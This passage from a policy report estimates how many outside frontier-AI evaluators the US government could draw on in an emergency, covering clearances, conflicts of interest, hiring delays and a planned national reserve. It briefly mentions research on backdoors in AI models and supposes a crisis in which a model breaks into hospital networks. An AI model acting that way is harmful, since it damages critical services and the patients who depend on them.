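Taking part in a joint test is weak evidence that an institute could assess a new model alone. Participants divide the work, and some of the models in the 2025 exercises were well behind the frontier. An institute might have contributed a set of questions in its own language, which is useful but very different from UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

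### Why the national totals don't add up

Adding up the staff of these bodies would greatly overstate the number of evaluators. UK AISI has 150 to 250 staff, the US centre 20 to 30 and the European AI Office 145, for a total of 315 to 425. By the estimates above and in earlier sections, only 90 to 130 of them are in the core pool. The rest are mostly policy staff, lawyers, managers and researchers who do other technical work.

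Part-time secondments would inflate the total further. If a ministry lends ten people to its national institute for two days a week, they amount to four full-time equivalents, and they appear twice if the ministry also includes them in its own count of AI experts.

Staff are harder to count at institutes that coordinate other organisations. France's INESIA brings together bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. One could count only the few people who run the partnership, or everyone at its member organisations who works on AI safety. The second count is much larger, but it includes researchers who would also appear in a count of French academics. China's network has the same problem on a larger scale.

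Individuals can also have several roles. Alessandro Abate is a professor at Oxford, a member of the EU's scientific panel and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, so three different lists could include him. SecureBio's biologists are a more serious case, because they work for both the EU and the US centre. If a new model seemed able to help people make a biological weapon, both would probably want their help in the same week.

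## How many outside experts the US government could call on in a crisis

If a new model caused an emergency tomorrow, the US centre could contribute perhaps 15 to 25 evaluators. By the earlier estimates, another 145 to 240 people at AI companies and independent groups have the right experience. The government could probably have about one of these outside experts working within four weeks if it had made no preparations, and about 18 if it had vetted and hired them in advance. These figures depend on a series of assumptions, most with little data behind them.

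### A map with few numbers

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams et al., November 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out where the outside experts are. Its six authors came from three research organisations, including the Institute for Law & AI. They interviewed current and former officials, consulted experts outside government and searched public information. They considered only US citizens, because a national security crisis would often involve classified work and non-citizens can't get a security clearance.

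The paper's survey of the talent has only three headcounts: just over 20 people at the US centre, roughly 50 hired by the Department of Homeland Security, and "hundreds" at the frontier AI companies. The last figure seems to include foreigners, since the survey describes many of the companies' researchers as foreign nationals. It has no figures for universities, nonprofits or independent researchers.

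The authors call any such map of outside experts a best guess, and it goes out of date within months as people change jobs. Their interviews indicated that the government has no complete list even of its own AI security experts with clearances, and that agencies often don't know what skills other agencies have.

The comparison of sectors is more useful than the headcounts. The table summarises what the Institute for Law & AI reports about each.

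| Sector | Advantages | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Daily experience with the most capable models | Many foreign nationals, high pay, equity |
| Large technology companies | Experience of protecting models at scale, more US citizens | High pay, equity |
| AI start-ups | Knowledge of particular products, lower salaries | Heavy use of equity |
| Universities | Deep theoretical knowledge, rarely any equity | Many foreign PhD students, scattered, unused to emergencies |
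| Federally funded research centres | Many citizens with clearances, existing contracts | Too few people to meet the need alone |
| Nonprofits | Specialised skills, public-interest motives, probably more citizens | Small numbers |
| Independent researchers | Flexible, sometimes expert in a niche | Often lack the degrees that federal recruiters expect |

The companies have the most experts, but they are also the hardest place for the government to draw experts from. The survey covers AI security talent in general, so even a complete version would overstate the size of the core pool.

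### Federal experts outside the US centre

Some of the easiest people to call on already work for the government or under contract to it. The Department of Energy's national laboratories study AI alongside nuclear, chemical and biological threats. They have one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and a partnership with OpenAI gave them access to some of its models. One person interviewed for the surge report said the laboratories had more expertise than people generally realise and were less short of staff than other agencies. A laboratory biologist with a security clearance could be very valuable in a crisis involving a biological weapon, even if they had never tested a frontier model.

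DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, has a programme called SABER to assess how secure AI systems are on the battlefield. In 2025 IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, was finishing a programme on backdoors in AI models. Both agencies mostly fund research by other organisations, so many of the people with hands-on experience are probably contractors.

Federally funded research and development centres are private organisations that do research for a government sponsor. MITRE, for example, works on red-teaming and on ways to check that AI systems are reliable. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint these centres as independent assessors of frontier models. It suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities, technical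 staff and existing defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

Nobody seems to have published how many people at these centres have tested a frontier model. The number could be three or 30. If it were 30 and two-thirds of them could start within a week, those 20 would outnumber all the company and independent evaluators the government could get that quickly.

The Defense Department may not be able to answer the question either. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had serious trouble identifying its own AI workforce. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that every agency list its experts and their security clearances. This seems an obvious first step and would cost very little.

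### The AI Corps and the Tech Force

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps shows why a count of federal "AI experts" can mislead. The department planned to hire 50 people in 2024 and roughly succeeded. But according to Tech Newsday's *Department of Homeland Security starts its “AI Corps”*, their job was to find uses for AI in work such as fighting fentanyl trafficking and online child abuse. The first recruits included a former product manager at an accounting firm and an AI specialist who had worked on education statistics. GovCIO Media's *DHS Leads Government’s Largest Civilian AI Hiring Effort* also describes the Corps as embedding experts across the department's missions.

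Few, if any, of these people would have been in the core pool. A number of them and the head of the corps have since left. The figure of 50 dates from 2024, and there seems to be no public figure for how many remain.

A newer programme, the US Tech Force, is much larger. It had brought about 500 engineers into agencies by November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). Most have probably never evaluated a frontier model, but they have already been through federal hiring, and some could run standard tests under supervision. If each of the US centre's 15 to 25 evaluators could supervise two engineers, the centre could use 30 to 50 of the 500.

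### Who can get a clearance

Citizenship is the first filter between the core pool and the available pool. The surge report notes that most people in the United States with PhD-level AI expertise were born abroad. The share who are ineligible can't be inferred from that, because many immigrants become citizens and plenty of evaluators don't have a PhD. But some company evaluators work abroad, in London or elsewhere. It seems reasonable to assume that 40% to 60% of company evaluators are US citizens.

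The share is probably higher at independent groups, perhaps 50% to 70%, because small organisations are less able to sponsor visas. Apollo Research's London staff lower the figure. Foreigners can sometimes get limited access to classified information without a full clearance, but this seems unlikely to give many people access quickly.

Citizens then need a clearance. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Past drug use can also be a problem, especially for applicants from Silicon Valley, and some agencies are much stricter about it than others.

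An agency can grant an interim clearance after an initial review of the paperwork, which may save several months, but some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can't do much. People who already have a clearance may still wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it.

Investigations may also be getting faster. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" before passing them to a human. AI probably speeds up only parts of the process, while interviews and difficult judgements still take time. If whole clearances took hours, this filter would nearly disappear for citizens.

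At a guess, 5% to 15% of the citizens in the core pool already have an active clearance, mostly from earlier government or defence work. With a year's notice, 60% to 80% might get one, allowing for those who would fail the checks or refuse to go through them. A first Top Secret clearance starts at a little over $5,000, so clearing 100 outside evaluators in advance would cost around $500,000, about the top salary for one person at METR.

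### Equity, employers and willingness

Financial conflicts mainly affect company staff, because they hold equity in their employers. Few would sell it for three weeks of public service, and restrictions that continue after the service ends could also interfere with their careers.

The government can reduce conflicts of interest by making outside experts "special government employees", who serve only part of the year and face looser rules. It can also grant waivers or keep experts away from certain decisions. But each case takes time, and officials may reasonably refuse to let someone with a large stake in a company assess its model. As a rough estimate, officials could resolve the conflicts of 20% to 60% of company staff, a wide range because so little is known. For independent evaluators, the figure is probably 80% to 100%, because they rarely have equity, though some have close personal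 ties to company employees.

Experts would next need their employers' consent. A company might want to lend people to the government in the hope of gaining influence, useful contacts or a reputation for helping. If its own model caused the crisis, it would have a strong public-relations reason to join the response. But it would lose the staff it most needed, and it might worry that they would share its secrets with experts from rival companies. Perhaps 40% to 80% of company evaluators could get permission. For evaluators at independent groups, the figure might be 60% to 80%, since public service fits these groups' purpose but many are very short of staff.

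Evaluators also have to be willing and free to serve. In a real emergency, many would probably see serving as a duty, and some would value the experience. Senior technology people have shown some interest in serving part-time. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that executives from Cloudflare and other firms joined Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit that had already recruited the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. Ethics watchdogs raised questions about the unit.

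A handful of executives is weak evidence about ordinary evaluators, who would get less prestige for doing the same thing. Some evaluators may distrust the administration, particularly after the White House removed Collin Burns from the US centre. Others will be ill that week or have small children to care for. Estimating that 50% to 70% would be both willing and available may be optimistic.

### How long hiring takes

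Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and legal restrictions exclude some groups. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the government can share the cost of a temporary worker with the person's employer, but for-profit companies aren't eligible. That rules out about 60% of the outside evaluators. Another route, for expert consultants, is open to company staff, but they aren't allowed to do work that regular employees already do. In a crisis, this could bar them from much of the US centre's daily work.

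Newcomers also need a building pass, a computer and access to the right files, which normally take a few weeks to arrange. Even someone hired on the first day of a crisis might therefore not produce a useful result right away.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Onboarding Critical Talent in Days* is more optimistic, arguing that the government could use its existing powers to bring people in almost immediately. This may well be possible for a standing talent pool, with the selection and paperwork done beforehand. It seems less likely for people the government starts looking for after the crisis begins, since hiring teams are often understaffed and may not know how to recognise a good evaluator. Without preparation, perhaps 10% to 50% of those who passed every other filter could start within four weeks, and reaching the top of this range would require unusual pressure from the White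 House.

### A worked estimate

The calculation starts with 95 to 140 evaluators at the companies and 50 to 100 at independent groups. It leaves out UK AISI's staff, who work for another government, and the US centre's staff, who are already available. It also leaves out academics and federally funded centres because there is no reliable count of their core evaluators.

The table assumes that the government has already built a reserve by recruiting people, putting them through the clearance process and arranging their appointments. Each percentage is a share of the people who passed the filters above it. The low column uses the lowest assumption for every filter, the high column uses the highest, and the middle column uses the midpoints.

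| Filter | Company staff who pass | Independent evaluators who pass | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | — | — | 145 | 193 | 240 |
| US citizenship | 40–60% | 50–70% | 63 | 104 | 154 |
| Clearance obtained in advance | 60–80% | 60–80% | 38 | 73 | 123 |
| No unresolved financial conflict | 20–60% | 80–100% | 17 | 45 | 96 |
| Employer's consent | 40–80% | 60–80% | 9 | 30 | 77 |
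| Willing and free | 50–70% | 50–70% | 5 | 18 | 54 |

In the middle case, 12 of the 18 come from independent groups and 6 from companies, although the companies start with many more people. An organisation's share of the core pool is therefore a poor guide to how many people it could contribute in an emergency.

Without a reserve, only the 5% to 15% of experts who already have a clearance could do classified work, and only 10% to 50% of those left could start within four weeks. This lowers the middle estimate from 18 people to about one (0.8). The low estimate is effectively zero and the high estimate is 5.

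The clearance is clearly the most important filter when the government hasn't prepared. If nobody needed one, the middle estimate would rise from about one to eight. Removing only the hiring delay would raise it to between two and three, and removing only the citizenship rule would still leave it at one or two. (A foreigner with no clearance requirement but a citizenship rule is no use to the centre, and the reverse is also true of classified work, so in practice the two rules would probably have to change together.)

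With a reserve, no single filter matters much more than the others. Removing the citizenship rule would raise the middle estimate from 18 to 32, and removing any one of the other filters would add between 8 and 12 people. For company staff, financial conflicts matter most. Resolving all of them would raise the number of people from companies from 6 to 15. Slightly different guesses could easily change these rankings, but having a reserve would still make a large difference.

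Academics would add a little. If 50 of them belonged in the core pool and passed at the same rates as independent evaluators, the reserve would gain about eight people.

### Why the filters are not independent

Multiplying the percentages assumes that passing one filter doesn't make a person more or less likely to pass the next. The clearance percentages apply only to citizens, which accounts for the most obvious link between filters, but others remain. For example, an evaluator who used to work for the NSA is more likely than most to have a clearance, to be willing to serve, and to have an employer who is used to such requests.

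Suppose half of 100 people pass one filter and half pass another. If the filters are unrelated, 25 people pass both. If the same people pass both, the number is 50, and if nobody who passes the first can pass the second, it is zero. Links like the one in the NSA example mean the true number is probably somewhat higher than the table's figure. The effect would be larger without a reserve, because the calculation then multiplies several small percentages.

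Employers' decisions have a different effect because each one covers many people. A 70% chance of consent means that METR might lend most of its evaluators or none, not that it would lend 70% of them. METR has 25 technical staff, at least a quarter of all the independent evaluators in the estimate, so its decision alone could change the total by several people. A decision by any large AI company could do the same. A government that planned for exactly 18 people could easily get 8 or 30.

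The experts also need specialities that match the crisis. If 18 evaluators were split evenly among cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the government would have six suitable people for a crisis in any one of these fields.

### The reserve that the government is planning

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to begin work within 120 days on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. Because the memorandum required only that work begin, the agency could meet the early October deadline without recruiting anyone.

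On 1 December the agency briefly published a draft recruitment website, apparently by mistake. The volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies (Wolfram, 2026, *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*). They would help officials understand "where advanced models are reliable, where they fail", which is very close to what evaluators do.

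The draft would avoid some of the filters. Volunteers would probably be special government employees, with looser conflict-of-interest rules, and the government would have their names before a crisis. But they would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already have those clearances, the reserve would exclude most of the people it needs, and in the middle case above it would have two or three evaluators instead of 18. The Institute for Law & AI proposed that the government instead choose people for their skills and then clear them. The final rules may well do this, since the agency withdrew the draft.

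Volunteers also couldn't advise on matters tied to their own employers. This rule is sensible, but it would prevent Anthropic's evaluators from advising as volunteers in a crisis over an Anthropic model. Their knowledge would have to reach the government through the company. Dan Meyer, a lawyer quoted by Wolfram, said unpaid service of this kind "has been tried, and it has been difficult."

The reserve may also not last. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* (2026) points out that the reserve has no dedicated money from Congress and no basis in law, so a new president could abolish it. The organisation wants Congress to use the annual defence bill to create a reserve of people with security clearances. Any reserve needs regular updating, because evaluators change jobs and someone who last tested models in 2026 may be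 of limited use in 2029.

### Work that needs no clearance

These numbers may be too low, mainly because much of the work isn't secret. UK AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview within days. The US centre leads on the government's unclassified tests. A foreigner without a clearance can test a public model on a series of hacking tasks as well as anyone. A crisis over a model already on sale might need little classified work at first.

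Secret information matters more when officials ask what a result means. To judge whether a model could help a particular group attack a power station, someone has to know what the group can already do and how well protected the power station is. The government could split the work, with outsiders measuring the model's ability and staff with security clearances comparing the results with secret intelligence. This would let it use many more people, if it had enough staff to put the two parts together.

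Experts can also advise the government without becoming federal employees. An official could call METR and ask how to test for a certain ability, or ask a university group to check an experiment's design. The middle estimate would be about 45 people if citizenship, clearance and hiring time didn't matter but the government still avoided people with financial conflicts. It would be about 74 if the government also consulted people with conflicts and took their interests into account. Britain could help too. Its institute has 60 to 80 evaluators who have already worked with the US centre.

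Advice is less useful than labour, though. Seventy-four people who can each spare an hour provide about two weeks of one person's work. They may also contradict each other, in which case someone in government has to decide who is right.

The government could also bring in outside experts through contracts. Contractors mostly avoid the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, and an existing contract can put a whole team to work at once. A new contract is much slower, because choosing a supplier under the normal rules can take up to two years. The law also requires an agency to have enough expertise of its own to judge what contractors produce, so the US centre's small staff would limit how much outside help the government could use, even if more were available.

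### The same people in the same week

Companies may also volunteer their staff. NSPM-11 asks defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint red-teaming and help with vetting personnel. Company evaluators could then help without being hired by the government, working from their own offices with their companies' computing power and full knowledge of the model. This would probably be the fastest help available in the first day or two of a crisis.

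It is less clear that the help would continue if it began to harm the companies. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says in a November report on preparing for AI emergencies that voluntary information-sharing between the companies and the government already faces hurdles. It expects this sharing to become less adequate as the companies have more to lose from transparency. They could have much more to lose in a crisis, because an honest answer from an employee might lead to a lawsuit or an order to withdraw the model.

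Even a company willing to help the government would need its evaluators for its own work. Suppose one company's model starts breaking into hospital networks. That company's evaluators have to find out why, reproduce the behaviour and test a fix. Every other developer has to check whether its own models could do the same, and its customers will want an answer within days. The companies might also ask METR and other independent groups to help, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

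Government agencies would also compete for the same people. The Treasury would want to know about the risk to banks, and the NSA would want evaluators for its own assessment. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA as having a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. Without one office to assign the experts, several agencies might call the same six biologists.

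If the companies kept all their evaluators and half of the independent ones were busy with other work, the reserve of 18 would shrink to 6, and the 74 possible advisers to about 16.
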